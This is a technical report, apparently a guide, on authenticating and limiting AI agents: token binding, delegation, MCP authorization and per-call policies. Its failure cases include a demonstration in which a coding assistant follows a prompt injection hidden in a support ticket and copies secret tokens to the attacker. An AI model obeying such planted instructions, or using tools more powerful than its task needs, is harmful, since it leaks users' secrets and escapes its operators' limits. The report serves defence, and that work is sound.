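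These protections can also fail because someone turns them off. Google's login library binds agents' tokens to their certificates by default. According to the source code in Debian's *_agent_identity_utils.py*, if the library can't find a certificate after several tries, it stops with an error message that includes the setting for going back to unbound tokens. A developer under pressure to fix a broken agent may well use it. The retailer could have its services reject unbound tokens, so that changing the setting wouldn't get the agent working again.

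### Renewing and retiring credentials

A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. The agent's software must obtain new tokens automatically for the agent to keep working, so a thief who controls the agent will receive those too. The retailer can stop renewal by disabling the agent's identity, but existing tokens will work until they expire unless the services that accept them check for revocation on every request.

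Deleting an agent may not delete everything connected to it. On Google Cloud, the agent's permissions stay in the policies as inactive entries until someone removes them. A replacement agent gets a new identifier, even if it has the same name and code, so it doesn't inherit the old permissions. This is inconvenient for whoever redeploys the agent, but safer than letting a new program take over old permissions just because its name matches. Microsoft keeps any user account created for a deleted agent. The account can't log in, but it doesn't appear as disabled, and an administrator has to remove it by hand. The retailer should also revoke any keys that outside companies issued for the agent, because the cloud provider can't revoke them.

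The main parts of this process are established standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published its method for binding OAuth tokens through mutual TLS in 2020, and DPoP in 2023. Its work on identity across several systems, known as WIMSE, is less settled. NIST lists both WIMSE and a proposed way to exchange a company login for access to another application among "emerging standards" that build on SPIFFE and OAuth. IETF drafts can change before publication and expire after six months unless someone renews them, so the retailer can start with the existing standards and should be wary of a product that works only with one draft.

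Identity systems for consumer agents are less developed. A shop can't control which identity a customer's personal agent uses, and if the customer has given the agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases.

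### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, sold by Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. In August 2025 a thief used stolen tokens to copy the records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat researchers, dates the activity from at least 8 August to at least 18 August.

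Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Neither is a confirmed count, and 700 might be a small share of Salesforce's many customers.

The thief took details of users, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases are a likely place to find these because customers paste technical details into them when something breaks. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them. Larsen and colleagues add that the thief used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

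According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. The thief didn't have to mislead Drift's model or find a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into either system, or why the company kept the tokens in the AWS environment.

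The tokens worked because they were valid and most customers' systems accepted them from anywhere. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses, so customers could have refused all others. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce system and failed because Okta had set such a restriction. Okta sells identity software and uses the same post to promote its support for DPoP, but a list of permitted addresses protected it. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't keep such a list because setting it up is laborious and every supplier has to help. Okta adds that many online services don't offer the feature.

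Shorter-lived tokens might have helped. According to Cloudflare's records, the thief first logged in on 12 August and exported the support cases on 17 August. A non-renewable one-hour token would have expired days before the export. But the export took just over three minutes, so a thief who acted immediately could have finished with almost any token. The stolen credentials also included refresh tokens, which an application uses to obtain new access tokens.

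Okta argues that DPoP would have prevented the intruder from using stolen tokens on another machine. That depends on where Drift would have kept the private keys. The intruder was already inside Drift's AWS environment and might have copied keys stored beside the tokens. If Drift had used a service that signs requests without releasing the key, the intruder could have misused the key only while still inside that environment.

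Withdrawing access was easier for some customers than others. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft later replaced its central OAuth credentials, which invalidated the affected tokens for other services too. But customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke that key themselves. Hugging Face also had to revoke and replace credentials after an intruder took some from its cloud systems (*Security incident disclosure*, July 2026).

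### Agent identities from Microsoft, AWS and Google

All three large cloud providers now offer identities for agents, but they store the credentials in different places.

In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which is generally available, according to Microsoft, administrators create agents from a template called a blueprint. The agent identity has the permissions and appears in the sign-in log, but the blueprint holds the credentials. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes two steps for an agent that acts on its own:

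1. The blueprint logs in, names one of its agents and receives an exchange token.
2. The agent identity presents the exchange token and requests access to a particular service. Entra checks that the exchange token comes from that agent's own blueprint, then issues an access token.

Microsoft prefers the blueprint to log in with a managed identity, a credential that Azure stores and replaces automatically, and advises against using passwords for blueprints in production. It warns that anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials can affect every agent under it. If the retailer put 40 agents under one blueprint, credentials stolen from the newsletter tool could expose the refund agent. The retailer should create a separate blueprint for agents that move money.

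Google gives each agent a SPIFFE identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. It binds access tokens for its services to the certificate through mutual TLS and adds DPoP for traffic through its agent gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a new agent can use models and its own logs, sessions and memories by default, but an administrator has to grant access to anything else. This default access is much narrower than that of the default identity that Unit 42 found could read every storage bucket in a project.

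Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity creates a workload identity when a customer deploys an agent through AWS's hosting service or gateway. Customers can also create one manually for an agent that runs elsewhere, as AWS's *Understanding workload identities* explains. An agent uses IAM roles to access AWS resources. For other services, it obtains a workload access token and uses it to retrieve OAuth tokens or API keys from an encrypted vault.

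| | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of identity | Separate type of application identity | Workload identity with extra attributes | Separate type of principal |
| What the agent logs in with | Exchange token from its blueprint | IAM role, or workload access token for the vault | Certificate |
| Agents on other platforms | Through federation or a helper program beside the agent | With a manually created identity | Documentation lists only Google's own services |
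| Weakness to plan for | One blueprint's credentials can expose many agents | A user ID in a request header is taken on trust | Developers can switch off token binding |

AWS's approach has a weakness when an agent serves several users, because a calling program can put a user's ID in a header and AWS doesn't check that this user has logged in. AWS recommends signed login tokens for production use.

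Google also has a vault for outside credentials, called the auth manager. Vaults keep keys out of configuration files, but an attacker who controls the agent can still request the keys from the vault. Google can prevent this for users' credentials in one arrangement, where the vault encrypts them and only the gateway can decrypt them, so the agent never holds a usable copy. When Google announced these features at its 2026 conference, Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* listed agent identities for Google's main hosting service as generally available, but the auth manager and the gateway's access checks were still in preview.

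### Whether agents need their own class of identity

AWS's *Manage workload identities with AgentCore Identity* describes an agent as a workload with some special attributes, in line with "established industry patterns". Microsoft and Google have made agents a separate class of identity. Both argue that older service identities suit software that is more predictable than an agent.

Unpredictability is a weak reason to give agents a separate class of identity, because a certificate identifies an unpredictable program as well as a predictable one. The case is stronger if a separate class helps with ownership, or with agents that are short-lived, copied, or serve many people.

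Microsoft lets an organisation record a sponsor for an agent, meaning the person or group accountable for it. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether every agent must have one. Microsoft also offers automatic transfer of sponsorship when the sponsor changes jobs or leaves, which is useful because an owner's name in a text field soon goes out of date. Forgotten programs that don't use AI cause similar trouble, so a company could reasonably want the same feature for all its workloads.

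Short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials, but they don't necessarily need separate identities. If the invented retailer handled 1,000 tickets a day and started a new agent for each, registering every agent would create 365,000 identities a year, each with grants to clean up. Microsoft limits some outside management platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint. At a steady rate, the retailer would reach that limit in six hours if it deleted none. It would do better to keep one identity for the support agent and start a new session, with new tokens, for each ticket. Ordinary workload identities already support this.

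If the retailer runs 30 identical copies of the agent during a sale, the copies can share one SPIFFE name while each has its own certificate. An investigator can tell them apart if the logs record which certificate each copy used. Separate identities make more sense when copies need different permissions. In Microsoft's example, sales teams in North and South America each have their own version of a sales assistant. Each version has its own identity, but an administrator can disable both versions through their shared blueprint.

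An agent that acts for many users needs tokens that identify both the user and the agent. Microsoft and Google build this into their agent products, but OAuth tokens can identify both regardless of the agent's class.

The best argument for giving agents a separate class of identity may be that administrators can write one rule for all agents, such as blocking any that Microsoft rates as high-risk. If agents have regular user accounts, rules written for people don't apply to them correctly, and Microsoft warns that a routine access review may remove an agent's access by mistake. AWS customers can get part of this benefit by grouping agents in a directory and applying policies to the group.

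However, a rule for a class only covers agents that someone has put in it. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them, may still use an older type of registration if they predate the new identities, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. A company that wants to block risky agents would have to move the older ones to the new class first or write a second rule for them. An investigator using Microsoft's audit logs also has to look up each identifier, because those logs, unlike the sign-in logs, don't distinguish agents from other programs by default.

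## Passing a user's authority to an agent and onward

Once the invented retailer's support agent has its own identity, the payment service can distinguish it from the clerk. The service also needs the identity of the user behind each request, because the agent serves people with different permissions. Suppose clerks may refund up to $200 and supervisors up to $500. The agent needs a $500 limit to issue refunds for supervisors, but if it applied that limit to every request, any clerk could refund $500 by asking the agent to do it.

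### The intersection rule

For each request, the retailer should allow only what three sets of permissions have in common:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to refund order 7319. The clerk may refund up to $200 on any order, the agent may refund up to $500 on any order, and the task covers refunds on order 7319 only. The agent can therefore refund at most $200 on that order. The table shows what happens if the retailer leaves out one of these three limits.

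| Term left out | What the agent could then do |
|---|---|
| User's permissions | Refund $500 on order 7319, though the clerk may refund only $200 |
| Agent's permissions | Nothing more for this clerk, but it could refund $2,000 for a manager with that limit |
| Task's permissions | Refund $200 on every order in the system |

An agent becomes a confused deputy when a service checks the agent's permissions but not the user's. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to give a friend a $450 refund can ask the agent to issue it. The payment service checks only the agent's $500 limit, so it pays. Hardy's compiler likewise used its own permissions to overwrite a billing file that the user had no permission to change.

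The rule applies to each request separately. Five refunds of $200 on order 7319 would all pass, so the payment service must also keep a running total and compare it with the limit and with what the customer paid.

Software outside the model has to apply the rule. The payment service can look up the limits each time, or the server that issues tokens can look them up once and write the result into a token. A token avoids repeated lookups but can go out of date. If the retailer lowers the clerk's limit to $50 at 10:00, a five-minute token issued at 9:58 still allows $200 until 10:03.

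The rule sometimes blocks things the company wants. A clerk who is allowed to open only the orders of customers they are helping might ask how many parcels arrived late this week. The agent could count them, but the rule prevents it because the clerk isn't allowed to read most of the orders. Ordinary software routinely handles this problem. A payroll program, for example, reads everyone's salary but shows each employee only their own. The retailer could similarly write a fixed function that counts late parcels and returns only the number, then let clerks call it through the agent. The function would have permission to read all the orders, so the agent wouldn't need it.

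When a customer writes in at night and no clerk is involved, the agent can only request a refund, as under David C's rule. If a fixed rule in the payment service then approves the refund, the authority comes from the retailer, and the log should record the payment service's rule, not the customer, as the source of that authority.

### Exchanging a user's token

The payment service needs evidence of the clerk's authority that the agent can't alter. The agent could simply forward the token the clerk received at login, but that token might cover everything the clerk can do. Token exchange, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020, lets the agent trade it for a narrower one:

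1. The clerk logs in, and the support application receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The agent sends this token to the retailer's authorization server, which issues tokens. It adds a token that identifies itself, and specifies that it wants to use the payment service.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. An optional field in the clerk's token, `may_act`, can identify who is allowed to do so.
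4. The server issues a new token for the payment service.
5. The payment service checks the token's signature, destination, expiry time and limits before it pays.

The new token might contain these invented details:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300,
  "sub": "clerk-114",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
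  "scope": "refund:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order": "7319", "max_usd": 200 }
  ]
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the clerk, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, which expires five minutes after it is issued. The scope is a short label for a kind of access and cannot specify an order number or an amount. The last field adds those details using another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to concerns about static, coarse scopes.

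*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both parties, as above. In impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the payment service can't tell that an agent is involved. If the agent sends only the clerk's token in step 2, delegation is impossible. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the server's policy determines what goes into the new token. The retailer should inspect an issued token to check that it has an `act` field.

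The authorization server can still limit an impersonation token, for example to one order and five minutes. But the payment log would attribute the agent's mistakes to the clerk, and the payment service couldn't apply the agent's own limit. That limit would take effect only if the authorization server had already applied it.

The standard leaves other important decisions to the retailer. The server may issue a narrower token, but it doesn't have to. It may also accept exchange requests from programs that haven't authenticated, although Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others. Cancelling the clerk's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens the agent obtained with it, so these should expire quickly. The token in one of the standard's examples lasts a minute.

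### Limiting where a token works

If every service at the retailer accepted the same token, someone who took over the ticket service could use the tokens it received to issue refunds. The payment service can prevent this by rejecting tokens whose audience field names a different service. Someone who stole a payment token could still use it there, unless using it also required the agent's private key.

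The agent should normally request a separate token for each service. Jones and colleagues explain that an agent requesting several scopes for several services at once is asking for every scope at every service. Suppose the agent needs to delete spam tickets and read orders, and both services use the scopes `read` and `delete`. A single token for both would also let it delete orders.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

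An agent may pass part of its work to another agent. Suppose a regional manager, who may refund up to $2,000, asks the support agent for a refund. The support agent hands the job to a payments agent, which has a limit of $1,000 because it also handles business customers. The payments agent exchanges the token it received for a new one, with these actor fields:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
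  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The payments agent is the current actor, and the support agent is the previous one. Under the standard, services must ignore previous actors when deciding whether to allow a request. If the payment service compared only the manager's limit with the payments agent's, it would allow $1,000, twice the support agent's limit. An investigator could see the whole chain afterwards, but the chain wouldn't have prevented the payment. The authorization server should therefore write the $500 limit into the new token.

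This is attenuation, the rule that permissions may shrink at each handover but never grow. For a chain of *n* agents, the intersection becomes

*U* ∩ *T* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

where *U* is the user's permissions, *T* is the task's, and each *A* is one agent's. Adding another agent can't make the result larger.

Macaroons are tokens that enforce attenuation with cryptography. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key or work backwards from:

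*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a condition, called a caveat, by using the current signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = 7319")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "amount ≤ 200")

The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the last signature. The payment service has *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check that the result matches the signature it received. To remove the $200 caveat, a recipient would need *s*₁, which they can't recover from *s*₂. They could add "amount ≤ 900", but this would have no effect because the payment service requires every caveat to hold.

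*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) calls such tokens a natural fit for delegation chains. The support agent can narrow a macaroon without contacting a server. Token exchange requires a server at each handover, but that server can refuse the handover, record it, and bind the new token to its recipient.

In the basic macaroon design, a service needs the secret key to check a macaroon and could use the same key to issue new ones. That may be acceptable within the retailer, but giving the key to a courier company would be unwise. Macaroons also don't force anyone to add a caveat, so a hijacked support agent can pass on all the authority it received. The original issuer should therefore start with a narrow token.

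### The current MCP rules

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, though one project can account for many downloads. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July revision, makes authorization optional. A server that supports authorization and is reached over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. A server that communicates directly with an agent on the same machine should take its credentials from its environment.

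Under the OAuth rules, the agent's software must name the server it wants to use whenever it requests a token. The server must reject tokens issued for other servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server also must not forward a token it receives to another service. To call another service, it uses a separate token from that service's authorization server.

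Suppose the retailer's order tool is an MCP server that also checks deliveries with a courier. It isn't allowed to forward the agent's token, so it obtains a separate one from the courier, which may not reflect the clerk's permissions. If the tool uses one powerful courier account for everybody and doesn't check what each clerk may see, it becomes a confused deputy.

The rules also allow permissions to grow during a session. When a token is too narrow for an operation, the server should reply with the scopes the operation needs. The agent's software can then request those scopes along with all those it requested before. This keeps permissions the agent still needs, but it is the opposite of attenuation. An agent that reads an order, issues a refund and then changes an address could end up with a token that permits all three. The retailer could start each ticket with a fresh token and have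 its authorization server refuse scopes the ticket doesn't require.

Whether an agent starts with a narrow token also depends on the server's developer. If the server doesn't specify which scopes to request first, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a developer might include every scope the server supports.

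Many servers do not follow these rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study in which Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live remote MCP servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. Open access could be reasonable for some of these, since they may provide only public information. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

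### Drafts for access between companies

The courier has its own authorization server, which doesn't necessarily accept the retailer's tokens. Normally, the clerk would have to approve the connection on the courier's website, and the retailer's login service would have no record of it. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose using the login service to arrange access when both companies already rely on it for logins:

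1. The clerk logs in through the retailer's login service, and the agent receives proof of the login.
2. The agent gives this proof to the login service and requests a grant for the courier.
3. The login service applies the retailer's policy and may allow less than the agent requested.
4. The agent presents the grant to the courier's authorization server, which applies its own policy and issues an access token.

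The retailer can then manage these connections in one place, but it may not be able to end them immediately. In the draft's examples, a grant lasts five minutes or less and an access token lasts 24 hours. If the retailer withdrew access just after the agent received a token, the agent could keep using the token for almost a day unless the courier cancelled it. The method also replaces the clerk's approval with an administrator's. It suits companies that sell login services, such as Okta and Ping Identity, which employ two of the draft's three authors.

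The draft prevents the agent from reusing a grant with a different company's authorization server. But it doesn't define how to handle the agent's own token or whether the grant should include an `act` field. The grant can identify the user and the client application, but may not distinguish two agents within that application. Parecki and colleagues leave these issues to later extensions, and warn that a client might combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token to exaggerate that agent's authority. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actor across several kinds of token.

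The May 2026 version of the identity assertion draft was due to expire on 22 November. The MCP project has declared a related feature stable. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the feature lets an organisation use its login service to decide which MCP servers its staff may use, and staff don't have to approve each one.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

A single refund might pass through the retailer's order service, a fraud check and the payment service. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that fixes the details of one transaction for all the services involved. The retailer's token might cover a refund of $40 on order 7319. If the order service changed $40 to $400, the signature would no longer match.

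NIST presents transaction tokens as a way to help narrow authority as agents delegate it. Under the draft, the token service narrows authority when it issues the token, but each service then passes the token on unchanged. Even if the fraud check needs only the order number, it receives a token for the refund.

An agent also has to request the token at the right time. Before the agent reads a ticket, nobody knows whether the ticket will require a $40 refund or none, and a token issued only to "handle this ticket" doesn't fix the amount. If the agent requests the token after reading a malicious ticket, the amount that the token protects from alteration may be one the attacker chose. The token service therefore has to check the request against the clerk's and the agent's limits before signing the token.

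Transaction tokens should last minutes at most, but someone who copies one can reuse it before it expires, perhaps to obtain the same refund twice. Services can record each token's transaction number and refuse repeats. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always feasible, for instance when several copies of a service don't share their records.

Transaction tokens work only within one trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls. Fletcher, Kasselman and O'Dell's *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) proposes a way to exchange a token for a grant that another domain can accept. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, adds fields for the agent and for the person or system that started its work. The main transaction token draft is further along. Its working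 group has reached consensus and aims to submit it for approval in December 2026.

### What "Delegation Without Trust" tested

Dantuluri and Sundi published their paper in August 2026. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the principles that the paper recommends. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

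- an attacker induces an agent to misuse its legitimate authority (the confused deputy)
- a thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere
- a prompt injection leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task
- an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more access than its task requires

They derive eight requirements from these. They rate MCP's authorization rules twice, once alongside three software frameworks and once alongside other standards, and the two ratings differ on three requirements.

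| Requirement | MCP among frameworks | MCP among standards |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's authority back to a person's grant | Partial | Partial |
| Narrow permissions at each handover | No | No |
| Bind credentials to their holder | Partial | Partial |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys and secrets automatically | Partial | No |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | Partial | No |
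| Keep a complete record that reveals tampering | No | Partial |
| Enforce permissions outside the model | Partial | Partial |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks that developers use to build agents. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test in LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a live model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements and prevented none of the threats. MCP offered partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other threats.

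Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The result is a warning to developers who assume that a framework will limit their agents, but it doesn't show that agents are unprotected in companies that have added their own controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a policy enforcement point that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each handover. They compared it with a system that gives every agent the same broad bearer token. In 2,000 randomised scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

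This result follows largely from the design. The broad token let the hijacked agent reach every action, while the broker's tokens covered only the assigned tasks, which contained 1.5 actions on average. The same tasks in an environment with 81,000 actions would have made the reduction look ten times as large. Dantuluri and Sundi likewise report the absolute numbers and stress that the broker's figure doesn't depend on the size of the environment.

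The test does show that the code enforced the limits the researchers gave it. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, as expected if its signatures work. In another test, a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's workload identity (an assumption the paper states). Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, but a broker on a separate machine would add network delay.

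The environment was synthetic and had no live model, so it couldn't show whether real agents would finish their work with such narrow permissions, or whether a company could write the right permissions for each task. Dantuluri and Sundi plan to test the broker with a live model and connect it to the frameworks.

### Two failures in practice

In 2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how an attacker could use a developer's coding assistant to steal secrets from a database on Supabase, a hosted database service. General Analysis built a test support desk whose database used row-level security, which limits the rows each user can read or change. Support staff couldn't read a table of secret tokens, but the coding assistant connected to the database through MCP under a role that bypassed row-level security. When the developer asked the assistant to show recent tickets, it followed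 a prompt injection that the attacker had put in one of them and copied the tokens into that ticket's conversation, where the attacker could read them.

The row permissions were correct, but the database didn't apply them to the assistant's role. Adding the developer's permissions to the check might not have helped, since a developer may be allowed to read the secrets. Checking the task's permissions as well would have helped, because showing tickets doesn't require reading the secrets or writing anything. The fix is to connect through a role that is subject to row-level security and can read only the ticket table.

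In January 2026, the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support requests. An outsider who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee and direct ServiceNow's AI agents. An interface for outside chat programs relied on a secret that was the same for every customer, and it linked a chat user to an employee's account by email address alone, so the outsider could bypass the employee's password and any second login step. AppOmni showed that someone impersonating an administrator could have an agent create a new administrator account. In October 2025, before the disclosure, ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts. It said it knew of no attacks.

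The intersection rule can't fix this fault on its own, because the system would apply it to the wrong person's permissions. The interface needs a separate secret for each customer and must require employees to log in before it links their accounts. Limits on the agent would still reduce the damage. If the agent had lacked permission to create accounts, an outsider impersonating an administrator couldn't have used it to create one.

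### Harm within everyone's permissions

Suppose a customer falsely reports that order 7319 never arrived. The clerk asks the agent to handle the ticket, and the agent issues a $180 refund. The clerk, the agent and the task all have permission for this, so the payment service pays. It would also pay if a prompt injection had caused the agent to issue the refund, or if the clerk were stealing from the retailer.

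Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks the confused deputy threat, which they define as an authorized agent serving an attacker's purpose. A broker can block such an action if it falls outside the delegated task, but it cannot recognise a bad refund within that task. An attacker who could arrange 50 such tickets on different orders could cost the retailer up to $10,000 in refunds that all satisfy the intersection rule.

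## Limiting an agent to the task it was given

The refund on order 7319 was an easy case because the clerk named the order, so the retailer could write the task's permissions into a token before the agent started. If the clerk asks the agent to "sort out this complaint", the task may require a refund, a new delivery date or only an apology, and nobody knows which until the agent has read the ticket and looked up the orders. Least privilege depends on knowing in advance what a task requires, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes.

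Many developers grant an agent every permission it might ever need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, and adjusting them as the task changes. Developers can't rely on agents to limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

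### Checking each call and its arguments

Hiding the tools a task doesn't need limits an agent only partly, because a refund tool that can pay $20 to a customer can also pay $2,000 to a thief. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) makes the same criticism of OAuth scopes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several popular frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but don't, by default, authorize each call.

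A per-call check compares the principal, the action, the resource and the argument values with a policy. The policy below covers the clerk's request about order 7319. It is written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, and its amounts are in whole dollars.

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource == Order::"7319"
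)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 200 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.refunded &&
  context.destination == resource.paymentMethod
};

forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount > 500 };
```

The first rule allows refunds on this order up to the clerk's $200 limit, provided the customer paid at least that much and the money goes back to the original card. The second forbids any agent from refunding more than $500. As in AWS IAM, the default is to deny, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

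Suppose the customer paid $180 and has had no refund. The agent proposes to refund $180 to the original card. The policy enforcement point takes the agent's identity from its credentials, the amount and destination from the call, and the payment details from the order service. All four conditions hold, so the refund goes through. If the agent repeats the call, the order service shows that $180 has already been refunded. The remaining amount is zero, so the third condition fails and the enforcement point refuses the call. It would also refuse a first refund to a different card.

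An attacker who controls the model can change only the values in the call. The check would be useless if the model also supplied the amount paid.

### Limits that no task policy can exceed

The `forbid` rule matters when the first rule is wrong. If somebody types 2,000 instead of 200 in the policy for a $900 order, the first rule would allow a $900 refund, but the `forbid` rule would still block it. The retailer should let only a few administrators edit the `forbid` rule, and should not give edit access to whatever writes the task policies.

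Cloud accounts offer the same arrangement at a higher level. On AWS, service control policies apply it to a whole organisation, and the AgentCore gateway can check agents' tool calls against Cedar rules. When Google announced its 2026 controls, Hemrajani listed allow and deny policies for agent identities as generally available. Principal Access Boundary, which sets hard limits on the resources an agent can reach, was in preview. Policies for individual tools and operations were still to come.

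These ceilings are coarse. An account-wide policy can keep the agent out of the payroll table, but it doesn't limit the agent to order 7319 when today's task concerns only that order, so the retailer needs both layers.

*Trident* (2026) limits what a task's policy can allow by having a model choose from a library of ready-made rule templates. The model may narrow a template but can't widen one or write a new one, so at worst it chooses badly from rules that somebody has already approved.

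### Three ways to obtain a policy

The retailer could write its refund policy by hand and have the ticket system fill in the order number and the clerk's limit. This suits a business that repeats a few kinds of task all day, but not a general office assistant, whose users ask for things nobody has planned for. Hand-written policies also contain mistakes, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns.

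Past usage is an easier source of permissions. The agent used 18 of its 240 permitted actions in 90 days, so the retailer could allow only those 18. But this list combines the actions from every ticket, so it includes refunds, which most tickets don't need. It is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the agent's permissions, but too broad for any one task. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool specifications, then revises them using records of harmless runs, which show where rules are too strict, and of attacks, which show where rules are missing. Before anyone deploys the new rules, a solver (a program that can prove logical statements) must confirm that they preserve fixed security properties.

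The remaining option is to have a model write a policy for each request. This handles unforeseen tasks, but the model may write a well-formed policy that is wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote policies in a single step. The model got the prohibition wrong in 62.5% of the policies meant to prohibit something, typically by omitting a deny rule and relying on a default refusal, which any other rule could override. It left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. For the retailer, this omission would turn "customers may view their own orders" into "customers may view orders".

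A company can combine these sources. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that picks the permissions for each task, and a list of permission combinations that no task may have. The list would prevent an agent from having permission to both read internal documents and email outsiders during the same task.

### Progent, Conseca, MiniScope and CapScope

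Several research systems produce narrow permissions automatically. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and Conseca (Tsai and Bagdasarian, *Contextual Agent Security*, 2025) have a language model write a policy for each request. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the permissions from the agent's plan. CapScope (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, *Authority Is Not a String*, 2026) gives different permissions to each agent working on a programming task. In all four, ordinary software outside the model makes the final check.

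| System | Derived from | What it produces | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The user's request and the tool list, then tool results | Rules on tools and arguments, revised during the task | A module between the agent and its tools |
| Conseca | The request, tool documentation and context the developer trusts | Rules on tools and arguments, each with a written reason | Code that checks each proposed action |
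| MiniScope | The agent's plan and each service's published OAuth scopes | The cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan | A checker that holds the user's credentials |
| CapScope | The developer's request and the names of the project's files | A ceiling for the task and a separate set of permissions for each agent | A check before each tool call |

**Progent** starts narrow and adjusts. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a model proposes adding permission to read mail and post messages. A solver then compares the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

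*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Updates to an agent's permissions need approval unless they only remove permissions. For example, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit messages to that name without approval.

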